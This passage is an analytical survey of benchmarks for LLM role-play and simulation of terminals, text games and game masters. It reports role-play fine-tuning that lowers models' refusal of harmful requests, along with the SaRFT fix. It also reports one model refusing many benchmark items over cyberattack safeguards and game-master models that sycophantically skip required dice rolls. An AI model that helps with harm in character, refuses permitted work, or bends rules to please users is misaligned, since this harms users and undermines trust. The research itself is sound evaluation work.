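In one scene, Maeve, a scheming fairy queen, tries to talk her way into a rival's tower. Claude Opus 4.1 wrote a shouting match in which she gives away valuable information (severity 5) and snarls with rage (severity 3). If she spoke six times, she would score 5 − 4 − 0.5 + 0.9, or 1.4. GLM-4.6, a Chinese open model, wrote a subtler Maeve and was marked down for one reckless provocation (severity 4), so she would score 3.5. Claude's Maeve was openly aggressive where the character would have been manipulative, so the problem wasn't that she was too nice. Yi and colleagues found that models often replace manipulation with open aggression in this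 way.

| Moral level | Average score |
|---|---|
| Heroic and altruistic | 3.21 |
| Flawed but good | 3.14 |
| Selfish | 2.71 |
| Villainous | 2.62 |

Most of the drop in scores occurs between flawed but good characters and selfish ones, so models seem to have trouble playing selfish characters, not just malicious ones. Letting models reason before replying didn't help. Villains scored 2.57 with reasoning and 2.59 without it.

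The scoring formula leaves some doubt about the size of the gap. Each turn adds 0.15 to the score, so if villains took about four fewer turns than heroes on average, that alone would produce the whole difference of 0.59. Yi and colleagues do not report the average number of turns at each level.

Yi and colleagues attribute the decline to safety training, pointing out that models lose the most points for traits such as deceit and selfishness. But loyal heroes had an average penalty of 3.43, more than the 3.33 for cruel villains, and loyal villains had 3.74. The model ranking is also ambiguous. Claude Opus 4.1 came sixteenth of 18 as a villain despite being near the top of a popular chatbot leaderboard, which fits this explanation. But the researchers don't single out either of the two models below it, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-Max, for strong safety training.

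Better evidence comes from Jun and colleagues, who found that the gap between moral and immoral characters widened after a model's preference training. Safety training, or something that comes with it, therefore probably makes villains less convincing. It is less clear how far this applies to models released in 2026, since all of these results are for earlier ones.

### When role-play training weakens safety

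The opposite problem is a model that plays the villain so willingly that it helps with real harm. CharacterGLM's annotators had rated safety as one quality among several. *Beware of Your Po!* measured safety directly by training 95 copies of LLaMA-3-8B on RoleBench, one for each English character, and sending them harmful requests. The original model refused 98.5% of these, while the trained copies refused 74.8% on average.

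Refusal rates varied widely by character. The copy trained as Freddy Krueger, the killer in a series of horror films, refused 23.5% of requests, and the one trained as Gaston, the bully in *Beauty and the Beast*, refused 44.7%. Stephen Hawking refused 88.9% and Queen Catherine 94.0%. Even the harmless roles lowered the refusal rate somewhat, so bad characters can't be the whole cause.

The proposed remedy, SaRFT, looks for risky examples in each character's training data. It uses the original model with two prompts, the role's profile alone and the profile plus unsafe instructions. If the unsafe prompt raises the probability of a training reply more than the role prompt does, SaRFT flags that reply. The model then trains on all the data, but a penalty keeps its predictions on flagged replies close to those of the original model. The next table gives average refusal rates on three sets of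 harmful requests for ten characters.

| Model | Before training (%) | After ordinary role-play training (%) | After SaRFT (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-8B | 95.1 | 73.0 | 87.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 94.3 | 81.3 | 92.0 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 98.1 | 91.4 | 95.2 |

SaRFT recovered between 56% and 82% of the lost refusals. None of the models had more than 9 billion parameters, so the method may work differently on larger ones.

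*Beware of Your Po!* also reports that SaRFT kept the benefits of role-play training, but the evidence is weak because the reported scores don't measure speaking style. SaRFT flagged about 41% of Gaston's training replies, compared with about 20% of Hawking's. Gaston's flagged replies tended to be more abrasive and exaggerated than the rest, so they were the ones most likely to teach a model to sound like him. SaRFT could therefore have made the model's portrayal of Gaston blander without changing the scores.

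A menacing character doesn't have to give anyone dangerous help, so a test can require both a convincing villain and safe behaviour. *RoleFUZZER* (2026) includes a villain in a game who must stay threatening and contemptuous and never admit that it is a game. If the player gives a real safety signal, such as the agreed safeword "lantern", the character must de-escalate immediately. A model fails if it turns into a helpful assistant during ordinary conflict or keeps making threats after the player says the safeword.

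## Simulating terminals, games and other non-human systems

Non-human simulation means having a language model act as a system such as a game, a Linux terminal or a spreadsheet. Users can tell a model to do this just as they can tell it to act as Sherlock Holmes. In a text game, the model can word a villain's insults in any number of ways, but it also has to keep track of the player's remaining health, which has only one correct value.

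In *SIMULBENCH*, Jia, Yue and colleagues (2024) divide simulation tasks by whether the target is human. They class ChatHaruhi, RoleLLM, CharacterGLM and RoleEval as human simulation, as work on the language style and knowledge of famous characters or professions. They built their own benchmark for non-human targets, which they thought researchers had neglected.

### How SimulBench works

Jia and colleagues began with Awesome ChatGPT Prompts, a public collection of 168 prompts from ChatGPT users. They removed the role-playing prompts by hand, kept 59 of the rest, and had GPT-4 write more in the same style. The resulting 109 tasks include a Linux terminal, an SQL database, tic-tac-toe, a password generator and a predictor of chemical reactions. Each task has a description, rules for the output and a first request.

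Some of the tasks are stateless, which means that the system handles each request separately, as a password generator does. Others are stateful. They have an underlying state that changes with the user's requests, such as the files on a computer or the pieces on a board. (The paper counts 51 stateless and 59 stateful tasks, one more than the total.)

GPT-3.5 plays the user. At each turn it can complain about a mistake, take the next step, or request something rarer or harder. At first it conversed with each tested model directly, but the models then received different requests. At the fourth turn of the password task, it requested 11 characters from GPT-4, 16 from Llama 2 70B and 28 from Mixtral. Jia and colleagues therefore had GPT-3.5 play the simulated system as well, three times for each task, and ended each conversation with a user request. The tested models write only the next reply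 to this fixed history, as in many tests of character dialogue.

Of these 500 scripts, 225 end at the last turn of a conversation. For the other 275, the hard subset, GPT-4 looked for the first request so difficult that GPT-3.5 had got it wrong. That request and each later one became the end of a script, so a script that ends on a later request probably has a mistake in its history.

GPT-4 also scores the replies from 1 to 10. One person checked 100 of its judgments and found both the score and the explanation reasonable in 83. In most of the other 17, the score was too high.

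### What the models got wrong in 2024

The table shows average scores for five of the 14 models.

| Model | Last turn only | First difficult request | Later requests | All 500 scripts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 9.29 | 8.62 | 8.13 | 8.74 |
| Llama 3 70B | 9.32 | 8.13 | 7.98 | 8.61 |
| GPT-4o | 9.40 | 8.65 | 7.57 | 8.59 |
| Qwen1.5 110B | 9.16 | 8.25 | 7.25 | 8.30 |
| Llama 2 7B | 8.37 | 5.46 | 6.09 | 7.00 |

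Among these models, all now long out of date, GPT-4o had the highest score on the easiest scripts, 9.40, but fell to 7.57 on the scripts whose history may contain errors. Harder requests explain part of that fall. The first difficult request is a closer comparison, because it comes before GPT-3.5 has made the mistake that GPT-4 identified. GPT-4o scored 8.65 there, so it lost more than a point on the later requests, while GPT-4 Turbo lost only half a point. Jia and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o attends to the history but hasn't learned to disregard the errors in it.

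It isn't always clear what a model should do about such a mistake. If GPT-3.5 put a bishop on the wrong square two turns ago, the tested model can correct the board or continue from the one the user has seen. Imitating a real chess program doesn't settle the choice, because a real program would never have misplaced the bishop. Jia and colleagues want models to resist earlier errors, which is sensible for a cipher but debatable in the middle of a game.

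The five best models did better on stateful tasks than on stateless ones, while most of the weaker models did worse. Jia and colleagues take this as a sign that strong models make better use of the history. The stateful and stateless groups contain different tasks, so the gap for any one model means little, but the fact that the gap usually reverses in weaker models supports their reading.

On average across all the models, the hardest tasks included chess, tic-tac-toe, a Python interpreter, a spreadsheet, ASCII art and two tasks involving ciphers. The models could explain the rules of a board game, but they couldn't keep the board accurate during play, and some even set it up wrongly. They did best on tasks where the output could take almost any form, such as suggesting startup ideas.

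### One right answer

A Caesar cipher replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. If A is 0 and Z is 25, a shift of 5 turns letter number x into letter number

(x + 5) mod 26

where "mod 26" means the remainder after dividing by 26. H is 7, so it becomes 12, which is M. W is 22, and 27 leaves a remainder of 1, which is B. "Hello World" therefore becomes "Mjqqt Btwqi", and no other output is correct. Most of the models failed at exactly this task, especially the open ones.

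The cipher text has to be exactly right. "Mjqqt Btwqj" has nine of the ten letters right, but it decodes to "Hello Worle". A reference answer was a poor standard for Hannibal Lecter's remarks about fruit, but it is ideal for the cipher, and a program can apply it without judging style or meaning.

The cipher is stateless. In a stateful task, the right output also depends on what happened earlier. Suppose a user is working in an empty folder, /home/ana, on a simulated Linux machine.

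| Step | Command | Correct output | Files in the folder afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `echo "buy milk" > list.txt` | nothing | list.txt |
| 2 | `pwd` | /home/ana | list.txt |
| 3 | `ls` | list.txt | list.txt |
| 4 | `mv list.txt shopping.txt` | nothing | shopping.txt |
| 5 | `cat list.txt` | cat: list.txt: No such file or directory | shopping.txt |

The first command creates a file and the third lists the folder's contents, so the file has to appear at step 3, although no earlier output has shown that it exists. The fourth command renames the file. A model that prints "buy milk" at step 5 has the file's contents right but has not accounted for its new name. Two of the five correct outputs are blank, which goes against a chatbot's tendency to always produce text.

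If a user asks Sheldon Cooper where his shopping list is, he might answer curtly, explain his filing system or accuse Leonard of moving it. Sheldon has a state too, since he should remember where he put the list. A tester can rule out replies that contradict the story so far, but no single reply is correct.

### Human roles in a non-human benchmark

The distinction between human and non-human targets is not always clear. SimulBench's tasks include a virtual veterinarian, an artificial sommelier and an etiquette expert, all of which are human professions despite the "virtual" and "artificial" labels. These three are among the easiest tasks in the benchmark, while other human roles are among the hardest, including a chess player, a cryptographer and a player of Gomoku (a game of getting five stones in a row).

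The difficulty of a task for these models therefore depends mainly on how exact the output has to be. In this respect, playing a cryptographer is more like simulating a terminal than playing a sommelier. Some of the difference may also come from the judge. GPT-4 may overlook bad veterinary advice more easily than a missing piece in tic-tac-toe, which would make the easy tasks look easier than they are.

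SimulBench uses a judge model to score every task, although many of the tasks don't need one. A program can count the characters in a password, check whether a chess move is legal or run a line of Python. Writing a checker for each of the 109 tasks would have been a lot of work, particularly when a simulated user can request anything. But judge models have general weaknesses, and here the judge also has to work out the correct output itself, so it can't reliably mark a cipher task if it can't apply the cipher.

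The scoring instructions also suit a chatbot better than a terminal, because they tell GPT-4 to consider helpfulness, depth, creativity and level of detail. A reply with no errors in content or format gets a 7 or 8. A 9 or 10 also requires creativity, which is hard to show when listing the files in a folder. Jia and colleagues wrote better instructions for comparing two models directly. These mention that a real system sometimes returns nothing, which the instructions for scoring a single reply leave out.

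### Scoring a change in the world

*Can Language Models Serve as Text-Based World Simulators?* (Wang, Todd and colleagues, 2024) checks models' predictions against real games, so it needs no judge. Its dataset, ByteSized32-State-Prediction, contains 76,369 steps from 31 small text games, each about a piece of science or common sense. At every step, the game's code recorded the state of the world before and after as a list of objects with their properties. The model receives the state before and the player's action, usually with the game's rules, and has to predict the state after. A program then compares the prediction with the recorded state.

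In one game, a cup is standing in a sink and the player turns the sink on. The sink's property "on" changes from false to true, which is the direct effect of the action. Then the cup fills with water, which the player didn't do. Wang, Todd and colleagues write these as two functions:

s₁ = F_act(c, s₀, a)

s₂ = F_env(c, s₁)

Here s₀ is the state before the action, a is the action, and c is the description of the game and its rules. The first function gives s₁, in which the sink is on and the cup is still empty. The second gives s₂, in which the cup is full; a model that stops at s₁ has applied the command but missed that the running water fills the cup.

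The researchers tested GPT-4 on 2,954 of the steps. The table shows how often it was right when something really did change.

| Rules given to GPT-4 | What GPT-4 writes | Direct effect (%) | World's response (%) | Whole step (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written by a person | The full state | 77.1 | 38.6 | 59.9 |
| Written by a language model | The full state | 76.1 | 44.1 | 59.0 |
| Written by a language model | Only the changes | 75.2 | 49.7 | 59.5 |
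| None | The full state | 70.8 | 24.4 | 54.1 |

GPT-4 was much better at predicting what the player's action did than how the world would respond. The figures for the whole step are higher than for the response alone, probably because in many steps the world doesn't respond. GPT-4 did well on properties that are true or false, and badly on ones that require arithmetic or background knowledge, such as a temperature or a camera's aperture.

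Even the best result for a whole step, 59.9%, is too low for a long game. At that accuracy, the chance of getting ten steps in a row right is 0.599¹⁰, or about 0.6%. A simulator would need 95% accuracy at each step to be right after ten steps as often as GPT-4 was after one. This calculation is rough because it assumes that mistakes are independent and that all of them matter, whereas a wrong temperature in a room the player never visits again does little harm.

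Four of the researchers also tried the task, on five of the games where GPT-4 had done worst. They averaged 80%, against 49% for GPT-4. They had chosen steps so that GPT-4 would be right about half the time, so these scores don't measure the usual gap between people and the model. They do show that people also make mistakes when every property has to match.

### Training on exact scores

A score that needs no judge is useful for training because a model can't raise it by learning a judge's preferences. In *RLVR-World*, Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025) trained a small open model with 1.5 billion parameters on the same games. The model first learned from a larger model's answers. It then made several predictions for each step, and training made the correct ones more likely. One version received a reward only for perfect predictions, while another received a reward designed around the task's structure.

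| Model | Nothing changes (%) | Something changes (%) | All steps (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 12.0 | 0.1 | 7.1 |
| After learning from a larger model | 38.9 | 24.2 | 32.9 |
| Reward for perfect predictions | 73.6 | 33.1 | 57.0 |
| Reward designed for the task | 83.7 | 33.8 | 63.2 |
| GPT-4 | 73.9 | 51.6 | 64.8 |

Wu, Yin and colleagues write that their model rivals GPT-4 overall. That is true of the last column, but judging by the percentages, nothing changes in about 59% of the test steps. A program that always predicted "no change" would therefore score about 59% without any information about the objects. It would beat the model trained on perfect predictions and come within about 4 points of the better version.

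The middle column matters most, and there the small model is still far behind GPT-4, as the researchers acknowledge. GPT-4's 51.6% is lower than the 59.9% in the original study because it comes from a test in which GPT-4 wrote only the changes, using human-written rules. Exact scoring settles whether a prediction is correct, but testers still have to decide which predictions should count.

### Simulators for training agents

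By 2026, developers were building such simulators mainly to train agents, which are models that carry out tasks by using software. An agent can practise on a simulated terminal, which never needs repairing and can produce rare problems on request. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team, presents models trained to simulate terminals, Android phones, search engines and four other kinds of environment.

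The prompt for the simulated terminal works much like a character's profile. It gives the operating system, the installed programs and the free disk space, and it can also set up a problem. In one example, a large package should download completely and then fail to install because the disk is full. The terminal must report a full disk from then on, so accepting another large file would be out of character.

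Some terminal output cannot be predicted. One sample session in the prompt includes a download speed of 8.53 MiB/s, but a simulator that printed 8.61 would be just as realistic. AgentWorldBench, the test that comes with *Qwen-AgentWorld*, therefore uses a judge model and gives it the real system's output for comparison. Judges of character dialogue also did better when they had something definite to check a reply against.

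Each of the 1,632 items in *GlobeBench* (Saban, Bannur and colleagues, 2026) has a history and a final action, which the researchers ran in software to get the correct next state. A program grades the replies where it can, ignoring harmless differences such as the order of labelled fields and failing any reply with a wrong value. A judge model grades the replies that the program can't, such as those that report the result of a game in different words.

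GPT-6 Astra came first of 20 models with 49.6%, followed by Grok 4.6 with 28.1%. Claude Opus 5.5 was third with 26.4%, although it refused 41% of the items, mostly because of safeguards against cyberattacks. It passed about 45% of the items it answered, but those items may not have been typical. There were 631 items that no model solved. Patronus AI, which made the benchmark, also entered its own simulator, which came second to last, so the benchmark can't have favoured it much.

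GlobeBench is a different task from the text games on which GPT-4 scored 59.9%, so GPT-6 Astra's lower score of 49.6% doesn't mean that models have become worse. GPT-4 received the exact state before each action, whereas a model in GlobeBench has to work out the current state from a history that can be more than a thousand turns long. In one game, Qwen 3.8 Max predicted that the player would craft an item, but the attempt failed in the real game because earlier turns had used up a quota. The prediction was plausible, and a judge that hadn't kept count might well have accepted it.

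Indirect effects again look like the main weakness, though the low score on them also reflects long calculations. Averaged over the 20 models, success was 43.5% when the action changed nothing, about 27% when it changed only things named in it, and 5.1% when it also changed things not named in it, as when turning on the sink fills the cup. Nearly all the items in the last group are long audits, in which a single wrong value fails the whole answer. One of them depends on a number that changes 49 times over 720 turns and never appears in the history.

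The same caution applies to length. Success fell from 42.3% to 11.4% when the deciding event was more than 40 turns back. Saban and colleagues found that this gap disappeared when they compared items built by the same procedure, so the longer items may be harder mostly for reasons other than length. But that comparison covers few of the very long histories.

### When the order of events matters

A model simulating an environment can reach the correct final state even when it gets an earlier step wrong. *World Agent* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a courier who brings a card to a guard, who then uses it to open a gate. A model might leave out the handover and still record the gate as open, even though the guard never received the card.

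In the main part of the benchmark, a model reads a story in instalments and uses software tools to make each event happen in a simulated world. A judge model matches the recorded operations to the events that the story requires, and a program checks the events' order, timing and causes. On the nine stories that all eight models attempted, the models met 69% to 81% of the requirements for single events and objects, but only 51% to 74% of those for relations between events. Every model did worst on causes when it had to build everything except the map. The program relies on the judge's matches, so a wrong match can lead to a wrong verdict about a cause.

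In the other part, models make predictions that can be scored without a judge. Qwen 3.8 Max scored 0.67 out of 1 with the exact rules and 0.15 with only a general description of them. Models given the general description predicted which processes would occur better than they predicted the resulting numbers. There are only six cases, but the result suggests that a model needs the exact rules to simulate a system, much as it needs a profile to play an invented person.

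### Game masters

*CriticaLLM* (2026) presents an automated game master, which runs tabletop role-playing games such as Dungeons & Dragons. It has to invent an original story on a given theme, apply the rules, make sure the players follow them, and adapt to what the players do. The role is hard to place on either side of SimulBench's division. It counts as a human role because people have done it for decades, but half of it is the work of a game engine.

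*RPGBENCH* scores the game's mechanics and its story separately. Its games have numerical variables, such as how much an ally trusts the player, and events with conditions and effects. For example, an ally might reveal a secret only if trust is at least 5, and revealing it might raise trust by 1. In each round, the model decides which events happen, tells the story, offers the player three actions and updates the variables. A program checks the events and the numbers, and GPT-4o rates how interesting the story is.

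| Model | Interest, rated by GPT-4o (0–1) | Rounds with no rule errors (%) | Event errors (%) | Variables updated wrongly (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.72 | 11.3 | 6.2 | 30.8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.60 | 55.4 | 8.1 | 8.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.54 | 76.5 | 9.4 | 3.4 |
| GPT-4o | 0.50 | 69.3 | 8.8 | 4.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.42 | 16.2 | 16.1 | 28.4 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet told the most interesting stories but broke the rules in almost nine rounds out of ten. It seems to have followed the logic of the game without keeping track of its state, since it made the fewest mistakes about which events could happen and the most in updating the variables. A player might not notice an update error until, for example, an ally's trust failed to rise after an hour of good deeds.

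Its lead in interest scores is less certain than its difficulty following the rules. When people rated a sample of 20 games, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash tied at 0.86, although GPT-4o had scored them far apart on the same games. One annotator's dislike of combat could lower a whole game's score, but it couldn't affect the count of wrong variables.

The simulated player in *RPGBENCH* picks one of the three offered actions at random, so it never tries anything the model hasn't suggested, as real players often do. Ma, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Stick to the Script?*, therefore use a less cooperative player in 100 games based on film plots. It knows only what its character would know, and it tries to rush the plot or accuses people before there is any evidence. If the narrator has established that the only key is inside a locked room, the player may insist that it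 took the key yesterday. The narrator has to respond while keeping the key in the room.

Judge models keep a list of established facts and check each of the narrator's replies against that list and against the plot points the story has to respect. The game ends at the first contradiction. GPT-5.2, the best narrator in the study, got through 20 turns without a contradiction in only 42% of games.

If the risk is the same at every turn, a narrator that survives 20 turns 42% of the time still avoids contradictions in about 96% of its replies. The method also magnifies the judges' mistakes. If they wrongly reported a contradiction in 1% of replies, a flawless narrator would survive 20 turns only 82% of the time. Ma and colleagues reduce such errors by having a second check confirm each contradiction before the game ends.

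A game master must also know when to call for a dice roll. In the horror game Call of Cthulhu, players must roll for risky actions, while routine actions succeed automatically. *Assessing Rule Adherence of LLM Adjudicators in Call of Cthulhu TRPG* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 models on cases of both kinds, which experienced players had reviewed. On average, the models skipped 9.26% of the required rolls and called for an unnecessary one in 0.08% of routine cases.

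Nearly all the mistakes therefore favoured the player. Chen, Shen and colleagues suspect that models trained to please users accept a player's statement as part of the story instead of checking it against the rules. The routine cases were deliberately free of risk, though, so borderline ones might have produced more unnecessary rolls. The test also leaves out persuasion and intimidation, because human game masters disagree about when those need a roll. Both depend on how well the player talks and on the listening character's personality, so they would be hard to score with a fixed answer key.
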